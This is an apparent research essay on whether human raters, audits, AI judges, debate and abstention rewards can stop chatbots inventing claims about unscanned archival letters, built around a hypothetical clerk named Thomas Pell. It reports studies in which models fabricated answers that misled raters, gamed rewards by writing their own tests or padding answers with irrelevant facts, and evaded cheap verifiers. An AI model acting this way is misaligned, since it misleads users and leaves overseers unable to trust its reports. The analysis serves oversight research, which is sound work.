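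Google disputes that these ratings train its models. It told the Guardian that they help measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, the time limits are a problem more for Google's measurements than for its training. The ratings could still influence a model indirectly, for instance if Google used them to choose which version to release.

Several OpenAI contractors who reviewed ChatGPT prompts reportedly lost their jobs for using AI tools to do the work (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI*, 2026). *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) credits the story to 404 Media. The agencies that audit for such AI use manage more than 10,000 contractors. A rater who asked a chatbot about Pell would be using one unsupported answer to check another, and the result would enter the data as a human judgment.

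None of the rules quoted in these reports covers claims that can't be settled online. Coyne points out that developers' technical reports often explain their choices about raters only partly or not at all. Coyne also describes two common ways to validate ratings: comparing them with the developer's labels and measuring how often raters agree. Neither would reveal that raters all trust box numbers, because the developer hasn't read the letter and raters who make the same mistake still agree with each other.

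### Evidence that feedback helps

Feedback training has also made models more truthful. In OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, the model gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The story model gained 23 percentage points once it and its reward model had access to the text. Wen and colleagues also trained models with the correct answers as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often.

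These gains were on questions where somebody could supply the facts. Raters can look up common misconceptions, and the researchers had the stories and answer keys. For the same training to help with Pell, a model would have to learn a general habit of not asserting what it doesn't know, and apply it to records nobody had checked.

Some evidence suggests that such habits carry over to other subjects. In *RLHS*, a model trained on simulated outcomes in the shopping task alone also improved on a general test of hallucination, from 0.44 to 0.50 (higher is better). Training on immediate feedback lowered the score only to 0.43. So training on checkable questions might make a chatbot more careful about archives, and bad feedback on one subject might do little harm elsewhere. But the test didn't include questions about paper records, and a model could learn to be careful only on subjects where raters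 tend to catch its errors.

The result of a simulated visit to Kew is only a guess at what the letter said, but Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation can help, because the chatbot's answer can't influence it. The simulation could be set to find letters about as often as real visits do, though someone would first have to make enough real visits to estimate that rate.

Developers can also hire experts, who should catch more of the crude fabrications. But without the letter, even a historian of the customs service can judge only whether a claim is plausible. Wen and colleagues' raters were experienced readers and programmers, and the trained models still misled them. The study didn't compare people with different levels of skill, though. Automated checks have the same limit if they can't access the text.

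A developer might reasonably reply that very few people ask chatbots about unscanned letters. If so, the total harm is probably small, and money for better ratings would do more good on medical questions. Raters would also see few archival claims, so a chatbot would learn how to answer them mostly from ratings on other subjects. Better ratings on medicine might make it more careful about archives, while ratings that reward confident answers about famous battles might make it less careful.

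### Hiding the letters from the raters

A rise in ratings is a poor reason to think that a model has become more reliable about undigitized archives, because in several experiments ratings rose while accuracy stayed the same or fell. The shopping results also suggest that training on uninformed feedback may make models abstain less often. The size of that effect in current chatbots is unknown, because the models trained in these studies were small and are now old, and the most relevant result relied on simulated raters.

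The experiments also don't show that RLHF is the main reason chatbots invent letters. A model learns to continue text plausibly before anyone rates its answers, and the shopping model already claimed unspecified features 20.9% of the time before RLHF. An invented letter about Pell could come from that earlier training.

Researchers could study this directly without visiting an archive. They could take a few hundred letters that volunteers had recently transcribed and show the text to only one of two groups of raters. Both groups would rate answers to the same questions about the letters. The researchers would train one copy of a model on each set of ratings, then ask both copies about other letters from the same collection and count the true claims, false claims and abstentions. The letters would have to have gone online recently enough that the model hadn't already learned their contents.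 Checking 500 answers against the transcriptions, at a minute each, would take just over eight hours. Paying for a two-hour search at Kew for each answer would cost £155,800.

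## How should a small budget of archival checks be spent?

Suppose a developer sets aside £30,000 a year to check what its chatbot says about unscanned records. A two-hour search at Kew costs £311.60, so the budget covers 96 audits, each a full check of one claim against the original record. The developer could use them to measure how often the claims are false, to correct the rewards that train the model, or to deter fabrication by penalising claims that fail an audit. Ninety-six audits are enough for a rough measurement, but probably far too few to correct the rewards in a training run.

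### Measuring an error rate

For a random sample and 95% confidence, the number of audits needed is

1.96² × e × (1 − e) ÷ m²,

where e is the error rate and m is the margin of error. An error rate of 10% and a margin of 3 points give about 384 audits. At $7.50 each, the price of a check against online sources, they would cost $2,880. At two hours of searching each, they would cost about £119,700. The number is the same whether the model makes ten thousand claims a year or ten million.

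A rough estimate of the error rate is often enough. If 70% of the model's claims about unscanned letters were false, 96 audits would put the rate between about 61% and 79%, which would justify telling raters to prefer an abstention. Comparing two good models takes far more audits. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 10% and 8%, the developer would need about 3,200 audits of each model, at roughly £1 million per model.

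Asking the chatbot several questions about the same series of records would save some searching, but claims about one series may tend to be right or wrong together. If the correlation between claims about the same series is 0.1, and each series supplies ten claims, it would take 730 claims from 73 series to match the precision of 384 unrelated claims. At seven hours per series, checking them would cost about £79,600.

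A larger sample doesn't reduce the uncertainty caused by inconclusive searches. If 10% of audits show that the claim is false and another 20% are inconclusive, the error rate could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, even before allowing for sampling error. The developer should report both figures.

### Adding cheap judgements

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to estimate an average from many automated judgements and correct it with a few full checks. Suppose a language model labels 6% of 10,000 archival claims as false. Among 100 audited claims, it labelled five as false, but auditors found in the records that nine were. The model therefore undercounted false claims by four percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 6% + 4% = 10%.

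The margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the judge's errors ÷ audits + variance of the judge's verdicts ÷ cheap judgements).

With enough cheap judgements, the second term is close to zero, and the number of audits needed depends on how often the cheap judge is wrong. *PPI++* (2023) points out that an inaccurate judge can make the estimate less precise than one based on the audits alone, so it gives the cheap judgements a weight, which can be low if they are poor. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies this weighted version to evaluating AI output. For any weight fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average even if the judge is biased.

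The table shows how many audits it would take to measure a 10% error rate to within 3 points, assuming unlimited cheap judgements.

| Cheap judge's mistakes per 100 claims | Audits, judge at full weight | Audits, judge at best weight |
|---|---|---|
| No cheap judge | 384 | 384 |
| Misses 1 false claim, flags 1 true one | 85 | 81 |
| Misses 4 false claims, flags 4 true ones | 341 | 266 |
| Misses 5 false claims, flags 10 true ones | 630 | 343 |

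The judge in the last row catches half of the false claims but saves only about a tenth of the audits. A judge who can't see the letter is probably closer to that row than to the one with two mistakes. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) that a judge no more accurate than the model under test can't cut the number of full checks by more than half. In their experiments, the savings were even smaller.

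A developer might also have several cheap judges, such as a catalogue search that costs pennies and a historian's opinion that costs a few pounds. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to this case. The extended method uses a single budget to determine which judges to consult on each claim and which claims to check fully.

### Correcting the training signal

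Suppose training should give a true claim a reward of 1 and a false one 0, but the developer can audit each claim only with probability p. If unaudited claims get 0, the average reward is too low. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by dividing each audited claim's reward by p.

The drawback is noise. If a share a of claims are true, the variance of the reward is

a ÷ p − a².

If 90% of claims are true and each has a 1% chance of being audited, the variance of the reward is 0.9 ÷ 0.01 − 0.81 ≈ 89.2, compared with 0.09 if every claim were checked. A true claim earns 100 if it is audited and nothing if it isn't, so each training step would depend mostly on which claims the developer happened to audit.

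It helps to start from a prediction and use the audit only to correct it. If Y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and f is the prediction, the reward is

f + (Y − f) ÷ p if the developer audits the claim, and f if not.

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, analyse an estimator of this form. For a single claim, its variance is

variance of Y + average of (Y − f)² × (1 ÷ p − 1).

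Predicting 0.9 for every claim lowers the variance from 89.2 to 0.09 + 0.09 × 99 = 9.0. An unaudited claim now scores 0.9, an audited true claim scores 10.9, and an audited false claim scores −89.1.

With this correction, 100 audits spread over 10,000 claims measure the average reward as precisely as fully checking 100 claims. Without it, the same precision would take about 991 audits. A prediction that varied from claim to claim could do better than a constant, but only if it were accurate.

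The earlier worked example counted every rating equally, and checking 2% of comparisons barely changed the model. An experiment in Wang's *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how much the weighting can matter. Wang trained a small language model on arithmetic problems that came with a suggested answer, which was right 30% of the time. The model received a proxy reward for copying the suggestion, whether or not it was right.

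| Reward used in training | Correct answers at the end |
|---|---|
| Cheap reward only | 32% |
| Checks replace 5% of cheap rewards, unweighted | 32% |
| Checks replace 20% of cheap rewards, unweighted | 45% |
| 5% checked, weighted by 1 ÷ p | 97.5% |
| 5% checked, weighted, used to correct a prediction | 96.5–98.2% |
| Every answer checked | 98.2% |

Starting from a prediction mainly made the model learn faster. Its accuracy averaged about 94–95% over the whole run, compared with 90% for weighting alone.

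This is encouraging if only a small share of answers can be checked, but less so if the total number of checks must be small. In the version with the most refined prediction, checking 5% of answers took 1,288 checks, and Wang had already used another 4,096 checked answers to build the cheap reward. At Kew, that total of 5,384 searches would cost about £1.7 million. Wang's checks were also instant and always right. Each result in the table comes from only three runs.

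### Can a penalty deter a model?

A large penalty might seem to make up for rare audits. Suppose a fabricated claim earns g more than an abstention, the chance of catching it is q, and a catch costs F. Fabrication gains g − qF on average, so it stops paying when

F > g ÷ q.

Suppose fabricating a claim gains 0.85, the lead that specific answers had when no rater checked, and carries a 1% chance of being caught. The penalty must then exceed 85 to deter fabrication. If only half of the audits of fabricated claims can prove the fabrication, the chance of being caught falls to 0.5% and the penalty must exceed 170.

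Large penalties make failed searches more harmful. Suppose searchers miss 40% of genuine letters and the developer treats every failed search as proof of fabrication. With 1% of claims audited and a penalty of 85, true claims would lose 0.34 on average, or 40% of their advantage over abstentions. Reserving the penalty for claims that the records contradict or that cite boxes that never existed would be safer, but it would lower q and so require a higher F.

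The formula comes from reasoning about people, who can respond to a threat before anyone is caught. Gradient updates, the small adjustments in training that make rewarded answers more likely, can discourage fabrication even if the model has no information about the audits, but only after an audit has caught a fabricated claim. The average reward still follows the formula. With 96 audits a year, however, there may be too few catches for the average to matter, and the model may learn to avoid only claims that resemble the ones caught. A capable model that had information about the audits might respond to the threat before being caught, but that would be a separate effect.

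Some training methods also limit the effect a penalty can have. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a method in which the model writes a group of answers to each question, and training compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group. The most common version then divides the difference by the spread of rewards in the group. A large penalty also increases the spread, so in a group of 16 the caught answer's final score can't fall below −3.75. As the penalty grows, the scores of the other 15 answers each approach +0.25, including those of any fabrications that nobody caught.

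Li and colleagues tested this on a model that wrote programs and had learned to cheat by supplying its own tests. About a quarter of its answers cheated at the start. When they could fully check only 10% of the answers that passed the initial test, raising the penalty from −2.5 to −11.5 reduced cheating to 2%. But cheating rose to 10% by the end of the run, and to 45% soon after they continued training. In another run with the same share of checks, they multiplied the correction by 3.1 after dividing by the spread, and cheating fell to almost nothing. A bigger penalty can therefore make up for fewer audits, if it isn't shrunk before it reaches the model.

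A caught fabrication should also score lower than an abstention. Suppose a group contains four invented letters and 12 abstentions. If the audits lower the inventions' scores only to that of an abstention, all 16 answers score the same and the model learns nothing from them. Li and colleagues instead scored caught cheating as far below an ordinary failure as a pass was above it, which reversed the push towards cheating in such groups.

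Audits could still deter raters in the ordinary sense. If raters knew they might lose a bonus when an audit showed they had approved a false claim, they would have a reason to choose the abstention when they couldn't tell whether a claim was true. *Optimal Contracting with Costly State Verification, with an Application to Crowdsourcing* applies the economics of costly checks to this kind of labour.

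### Which claims to audit

The economic theory goes back to Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). In Townsend's model, only the owner knows how much money they have, unless someone pays to verify it. If checks can't be random, the best contract resembles a loan in which the lender checks only borrowers who say they can't repay in full. Checking full repayments would be a waste, because nobody gains by falsely claiming to have enough money.

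By the same logic, a developer should audit specific claims rather than abstentions, since raters seldom reward an abstention. But the threat of a check can make a borrower tell the truth because the borrower knows how much they have. A chatbot may have no information about whether the letter exists, in which case the threat can only make it more cautious.

Li and colleagues compared ways of choosing among specific answers. They fully checked about a third of the passing answers and applied the same penalty each time.

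| Answers that got a full check | Answers that cheated in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Single answers at random | 46–56% |
| Whole groups in random order | 36–52% |
| Whole groups, those with the fewest passes first | Almost none |

The successful method also used about half as many checks as the random ones, because fewer answers passed once cheating declined. It worked because training reinforces a passing answer more strongly when few others in its group pass. In a group of 16, a cheating answer gets a weight of 3.75 if it is the only one to pass, but 0.56 if it is one of 12. For a question about the Bristol customs service, this would mean auditing the single answer that names Thomas Pell when the other 15 say they can't confirm anything.

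Targeting reduced the number of checks needed, but not to a small number. The same method failed when the researchers could check only 10% of passing answers, but worked when they could check 20%. Each run produced 10,240 answers, so checking 20% of the passing ones probably still meant hundreds of checks. The researchers tested the method on two programming tasks where a full check was easy and reliable. An archival search is harder and less reliable.

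The timing of audits also matters. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that must pay a fee each time it sees its reward. In the simplest case, where it chooses repeatedly among a few options, the best strategy is to pay for a while and then stop for good, because information is most useful while many choices remain. A learner that considers only the next payment tends to stop too early, since one more result rarely changes its choice. The fee also makes the worst-case total loss over n choices grow like n^(2/3), compared with n^(1/2) when rewards are free to see. For a million choices, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 compared with 1,000.

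This favours doing most audits early in training. But the options in that model are fixed, while a chatbot can develop new ways of inventing letters, so stopping the audits altogether would be risky.

Other researchers use a quick check to decide when a full one is needed. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best such policy has two thresholds. It rejects answers that score below the lower one, accepts those that score above the upper one and sends the rest for a full check. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, October 2026) extends this to several quick checkers, with software that learns which one to use. The method also sends a small random share of the confident decisions for a full check, because a checker's confident mistakes would otherwise go undetected.

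Those random checks would be essential for archival claims. On one set of mathematics problems, the cheap checkers gave even wrong answers an average score of about 0.83 out of 1. A fluent but invented claim about Pell could score just as high and never fall in the uncertain middle range. Hajihashemi and Shen's method accepted 16% of the wrong answers on those problems, compared with 58% and 77% for the two single checkers, but it used a full check on about 20% of all answers. At that rate, the searches for 1,000 archival claims would cost about £61,000.

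A developer can target some audits and still estimate the overall error rate, as long as it records each claim's chance of being chosen. Suppose 200 of 1,000 claims look suspicious. The developer audits a random 40 of these and finds 20 false, then audits a random 16 of the other 800 and finds two false. The raw error rate is 22 out of 56, or 39%. But each suspicious claim audited represents five claims, and each of the others represents 50, so the weighted estimate is (20 × 5 + 2 × 50) ÷ 1,000 = 20%. Half of that estimate comes from the two false claims found in the second group, so it would be unwise to audit many fewer claims from that group.

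### Agreement is no substitute

Asking three raters instead of one is far cheaper than a search at Kew, but if they judge only by plausibility, no calculation based on their ratings can show whether the letters a chatbot describes exist. The raters would give the same ratings, and agree with each other just as often, whether the archive held every plausible letter or none of them.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a version of this for automated checkers. If a checker accepts some wrong answers, the complete record of training looks the same as if all the accepted answers were right. More results from the same checker therefore can't reveal the errors, and no method that uses only those results is guaranteed to reduce wrong answers without also losing right ones.

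The researchers also trained a small model to replace digits in a sequence, using a checker that tested only the last two digits. The prompt contained a hint with the right ending and the wrong beginning. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When they audited a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% were correct.

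Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, reach a similar conclusion about a supervisor who never spends more than a fixed amount on checking an answer. If a check costs more than that, true and invented answers look the same to the supervisor and earn the same reward. They apply the result to checks on a finished model and exclude training data, for which annotators may have more time. But the same problem arises in training when the evidence is an unscanned letter. Random audits avoid this problem by spending a lot on a few answers. Auditing 1% of answers at Kew costs an average of £3.12 per answer, but spending £3.12 on every answer would be too little to check any of them.

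Agreement still has some value when raters have different evidence. If one has read the letter and another has found Pell's dismissal in a staff register, their two opinions are better evidence than one. Even agreement based on plausibility can serve as a low-effort judgement in prediction-powered inference, because the audits measure how informative it is.

### When the results arrive late

A search at Kew takes about four weeks, or ten with a copy of the page. Krueger and colleagues assume that a learner sees its reward at once, and Li and colleagues used the results of their checks in the same training step. Wang distinguishes an audit during a task, which can change what the model does next, from a check afterwards, which can only improve later attempts. An archival search will nearly always finish too late to be anything but a check afterwards.

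By the time the result of an archival check arrives, the model may have changed. Ordinary RLHF already has a mild form of this problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers fit the reward model to answers from an early version of the main model, then use it to train later versions. A developer could give more weight to late audits of answers that the current model is more likely to produce than the old one was. If the probability of an answer has risen from 1% to 30%, its audit would count 30 times as much. But one such answer could then dominate the data, and weighting can't correct for a kind of fabrication that the old model never produced.

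The simplest alternative is to train in rounds, collecting a batch of claims, waiting for the results of the archival checks and then updating the reward model. A ten-week wait allows about five rounds a year. The developer could continue other training during the wait, but should measure the error rate again afterwards.

The developer could also avoid the wait by having volumes transcribed before training begins and using them as an answer key. The £119,700 that would pay for 384 searches could instead buy copies of about 190 volumes of 400 pages, and machine transcription would add less than $1,000, not counting the time to check it. The developer could then ask the model thousands of questions about those volumes and score the answers during training, provided it kept the transcriptions out of the training data. The results would be most reliable for similar records, so it would make sense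 to choose the volumes at random from many series and keep a few dozen searches for claims about everything else.

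## Can AI systems check, or admit, what no rater can look up?

A developer who can pay for only a few dozen archival searches will want a cheaper way to handle the other claims. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI output that people can't fully check unaided. Some of these methods have AI systems check each other, and others train a model to admit ignorance or supply its evidence. How much they could help with the claim about Thomas Pell depends largely on whether any system has the text of the letter.

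### Debate about a text the judge can't see

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. The judge may miss a flaw in an argument but recognise it once the opposing debater points it out. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. Each debater defended one of two possible answers over three rounds. A program compared each quotation with the story and marked it as verified if the words matched. The researchers told the judges to trust only verified quotations.

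| Help the judge had | AI judge was right | Human judge was right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One model arguing for an assigned answer | 54% | 78% |
| Two models arguing for opposite answers | 76% | 88% |

The middle row resembles ordinary chatbot use, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, because someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer hears only one side. In Khan and colleagues' one-sided sessions, the model defended the wrong answer half the time, and it could quote the passages that suited its case and leave out the rest. In about three-quarters of the sessions where human judges went wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence from the model. In a debate, the opponent could quote that evidence. When the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, AI judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate with a single advocate.

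This worked because the debaters had the text and the program could check their quotations against a copy. When the researchers removed the quotation system, AI judges became less accurate, since the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, such a debater could invent an alternative story that the judge could not expose.

In a debate about Pell, both debaters would have to invent their evidence. One could quote a letter from the Collector dismissing Pell, and the other could quote a letter promoting Pell. Nothing they wrote would depend on what is in box 212. A judge who gave the claim a 30% chance of being true before the debate would have no good reason to change that estimate afterwards, unless a debater cited a relevant published fact.

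Debate based on general knowledge can help judges a little. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had AI debaters argue about ten scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life, using only their existing knowledge. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, on questions where guessing would score 50%. Hearing from a single advocate didn't improve it. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be chance. The debaters' training data probably covered these subjects, but it can't have included a letter that no one has read.

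A version that takes less compute uses one model to propose an answer and another to criticise it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and logic puzzles. Adding a critic beat using a single advocate in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just accepting them. Leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so one independent critique was enough.

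A critic of the reply about Pell would be no better able than the judge to check what the letter says. But it might point out that the port's correspondence stops at box 90, or that a published staff list includes no clerk called Pell. The judge could check points like these in a few minutes.

Debate would become much more useful if the developer bought a scan of the 1846 letters. Two models could read the transcription of a 400-page volume and quote from it, and the rater would have to read only their debate. Khan and colleagues limited their debates to 900 words, but the stories they used were far shorter than such a volume, so this would need testing.

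### When the web decides what is true

Developers can also replace the rater with software that searches the web. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) used this method to reward a model during training. An AI system splits an answer into separate claims, searches Google for each, and decides whether the results support it. An earlier version took about two minutes per answer, but this one takes less than five seconds, which is fast enough to use in training.

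If an answer contains T claims and the search supports F of them, the reward in the main version is

F ÷ (T + 1), plus 0.1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to the original model's.

The researchers added the 0.1 because models found ways around the rest. When asked who Leon Wildes was in an early experiment, the model said that he was an immigration attorney and that details weren't readily available, then recited correct facts about immigration law.

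On average across six tests, training raised the share of supported claims from 45.0% to 68.1% and the number of supported claims per answer by 23%. These results come from automatic checks because human checking would have cost too much.

However, the reward penalizes claims that can be checked only in paper records, even when they are true. An answer with nine supported claims about Victorian customs earns 9 ÷ 10 = 0.90 from the first part of the formula. If the model adds a true sentence about a letter that exists only in a box at Kew, the search finds nothing and the score falls to 9 ÷ 11 = 0.82. An invented letter would lower the score by the same amount. Adding a familiar fact about the port instead would raise it to 0.91. Training therefore pushes the model towards claims that can be supported online.

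This scoring may not even discourage invention. If someone asks only about Pell, an abstention contains no claims and scores 0 ÷ 1, while an invented dismissal scores 0 ÷ 2, so both get zero. The 0.1 for the better answer breaks the tie, and the judge may well award it to the invention because it answers the question. A page of correct facts about the customs service would score higher than either.

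A developer could reduce the problem by scoring claims that online sources contradict differently from claims they don't mention. In JSFactCheckBench, 29% of claims had too little evidence online for a verdict, and Chen and colleagues' formula would count them as failures. Giving them a neutral score would avoid penalizing true archival claims, but claims about real and invented letters would still get the same score.

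Some theoretical work also defines "true" as "in the collection." *Innovation* (2026) describes an influential framework in which a fact is anything in the body of documents the training text comes from. If that body is Wikipedia, anything absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination. This definition is convenient for proofs, but under it a correct report of the letter about Pell would be a hallucination.

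### More AI judges

A developer might try to compensate for an unreliable AI judge by taking a majority vote over several calls. Iyengar (2026) tested this in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* using published verdicts from eight AI judges. On a set of mathematics problems, replacing a single judge with a majority of nine calls to judges raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. About a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges, so asking again mostly repeated the mistake.

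On graduate-level science questions, nine calls instead reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. Voting can't remove an error that most voters share, as with repeated machine readings of the same page. A fluent reply about Pell that fits the period would probably fool most judges who hadn't seen the letter.

The judges' mistakes may also match the chatbot's. Kawada and Kellis (2026) found in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* that, across twelve models, a wrong suggestion was more persuasive if the model was already likely to give that answer. A checker with similar training to the chatbot may therefore be especially likely to accept the chatbot's inventions. Putting the judges in a chain doesn't help either, since Mason and Anand prove that if each judge sees only what the previous one passed on, later judges never have more information than the first.

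### Rewarding "I don't know"

Since nobody can tell the chatbot what the letter says, it may be better to train it to admit that it doesn't know. Ordinary tests discourage this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so even a guess that is unlikely to be right scores better on average than abstaining.

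"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also explains how a model's wrong answers arise. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, then according to the paper, a model trained only on that text should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A detail about one clerk in an unread letter is a fact of this kind, and it doesn't appear in the training text at all.

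A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k, a model that is right with probability p should answer only when

p > k ÷ (1 + k).

With k at 1, the AI system should answer when it has more than a 50% chance of being right, and with k at 9, when it has more than a 90% chance. If 30% of its claims about unscanned letters are true, it should abstain under either rule.

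In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with k set to 1. The table shows how one small model did on a set of factual questions when it could read retrieved documents. The remaining responses, neither right nor wrong, are abstentions.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Same score for wrong answers and abstentions | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
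| Abstentions score above wrong answers | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the second row, the model in the third gave up a few right answers and avoided about half of the wrong ones.

This training used an answer key, which doesn't exist for box 212. But a developer can know that the model hasn't read a letter without knowing what the letter says. The developer could write questions about records that nobody has scanned, transcribed or quoted in print, then reward "I can't confirm that" and penalise any specific answer. This would occasionally penalise a lucky guess, which is a small loss. Wei and colleagues describe a similar variant that rewards abstention on questions the model got wrong in all 256 attempts. The developer would pay no archive fees, though someone would have to search the published literature first.

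Too much of this training could teach the model to refuse everything. *KARL* (2026) points out that when training compares a group of answers and each is either wrong or an abstention, it always favors the abstentions, which can lead to blanket refusal. Questions about unscanned letters would produce almost only groups like these. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives failures of this kind mathematically and presents them as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal.

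The developer would therefore have to mix in questions that the model can answer. For those, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) proposes lowering the reward for abstaining when the model is more likely to get the question right.

How often a model overstates what it knows seems to depend only partly on how capable it is. *K-Bench* (2026), a test based on real scientific requests, found overclaiming in 6.4% to 68.2% of assessments, depending on the model. Two models with almost the same overall score had rates of 9.7% and 32.6%. The test can't show which training choices made the difference, but it suggests that developers could make a model more candid without making it much more capable.

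### Can a model report what it knows?

Asking the chatbot how sure it is takes almost no effort. Mason and Anand tried this with four small models, using 100 questions with known answers and 100 designed to make the models invent answers. When a right answer and an invented one are picked at random, the model's stated confidence was higher for the right one only about 28% to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected by chance.

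The probabilities the model gave to each possible next word produced better results. A model that spreads its probability over many words is less certain, and this measure ranked such pairs correctly about 76% of the time. But the models produced invented citations with more certainty than real ones, perhaps because a plausible author and year are easy to write. An archival reference is also easy to invent in the right format, so this measure may be least reliable for claims like the one about Pell.

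The text of an answer can't show whether a letter is real, because an accurate report and a convincing invention can be word for word the same. Mason and Anand also prove that a model can't meet their definition of honesty if it has only the question to go on. Suppose the letter about Pell exists in one world but not in another, and the model must answer correctly at least 90% of the time in the first and abstain at least 90% of the time in the second. The model sees the same question in both worlds, so it must behave the same way in both. Its rates of answering correctly and abstaining would then have to total at least 180%, but they can't total more than 100%.

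The proof uses a stricter definition of honesty than the usual one. A person who hadn't read the letter could honestly say "I don't know" in both worlds. The proof therefore allows for a model that abstains about every letter it hasn't read. It rules out a model that, without seeing any evidence, reports the real letters and doesn't invent others.

Training would probably have to teach such caution on questions with known answers and rely on it carrying over to other questions. The closest evidence comes from *Spilling the Beans* (2025), which studies models trained to say whether an earlier answer of theirs was true. That honesty carried over to other situations. The researchers then trained a model on hard questions to which it kept giving the same wrong answer, so its beliefs differed from the truth. Most of the carry-over disappeared when the admissions they trained it to make were true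 but contradicted its beliefs, and much of it returned when the admissions were false but matched its beliefs.

A habit of reporting beliefs seems to be what carries over. That would still be useful for archival claims if a model could tell that it had no source for the letter and said so. But a model that had picked up a false story about Pell from a website could honestly repeat it. The experiment also didn't involve archival questions.

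Existing tests of honesty may miss the problem too. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) notes that most of them use questions that people can't answer either, such as who will win a future election. They leave out simple facts that were missing from a model's training data. A model could learn to recognise unsolved problems and future events and still invent an answer about Pell, because the question looks answerable.

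### Requiring evidence with the claim

A developer could also require the chatbot to support each archival claim with a full catalogue reference, a quotation or an image of the page, much as Wiki Education asks contributors for the supporting passage. Software would test whatever it could and label the rest as unverified. If a claim passed a test, its label should state which one, since finding a reference is much weaker evidence than reading the page.

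| Cheap test | What a pass doesn't show |
|---|---|
| The catalogue lists the reference | That the box contains the letter |
| The dates of the series include March 1846 | That anyone wrote the letter |
| A printed staff list names Thomas Pell | How Pell came to leave |
| The chatbot gives the same details when asked again | That it isn't repeating the same invention |
| The quotation matches an online transcription | That the transcription is right, or that no later letter reversed the decision |
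| An image shows the words and the reference | That the image is genuine |

The repetition test can expose some inventions straight away. Kalai and colleagues asked a model for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong. If the model names the clerk as Thomas Pell in one answer and William Hobbs in the next, the user has good reason to drop the claim.

For a new chatbot, these tests might be quite informative. If 30% of its archival claims are true, and all of the true claims and half of the false ones pass the catalogue test, a claim that passes has a 46% chance of being true. But if training on the test taught the chatbot to cite real boxes, so that 95% of its false claims passed, a pass would raise the chance only from 30% to 31%. It would be better to keep some of the tests out of training.

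Software separate from the chatbot should also run the tests and attach the labels. On problems with logical constraints, Kawada and Kellis found that models adopted suggested answers 93% to 100% of the time even though they had correctly judged those answers invalid. A chatbot might similarly find that box 212 isn't in the catalogue and cite it anyway.

### How much should evidence pay?

A model will supply real evidence only if that pays better than doing without. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied this with small models that had to judge computer programs. A model could call a program correct, which no test can prove, and earn a fixed reward b. Or it could call the program buggy and give an input that made it fail, which earned r if the input worked. If a model finds a working input with probability p, looking for one pays better on average when

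p × r > b.

In their experiments, no run that started above this threshold ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. In runs that started below it, models usually stopped looking for bugs and called buggy programs correct, unless their bug-finding improved quickly enough. Rewarding evidence too heavily also did harm. When p × r was three times b, both models tested on code called about half of the correct programs buggy.

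The same condition applies to a chatbot that can either assert an archival claim without evidence or attach a page that software can match. If an unsupported claim earns 0.5 and the chatbot finds a matching page 10% of the time, the reward for finding one must be more than 5. If the records exist only on paper, the chatbot can never find a matching page, so no reward is high enough. The developer can only lower the reward for an unsupported claim until it is less than the reward for abstaining. This takes no archival research, but it also discourages true claims that the chatbot can't support.

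### Putting a price on each claim

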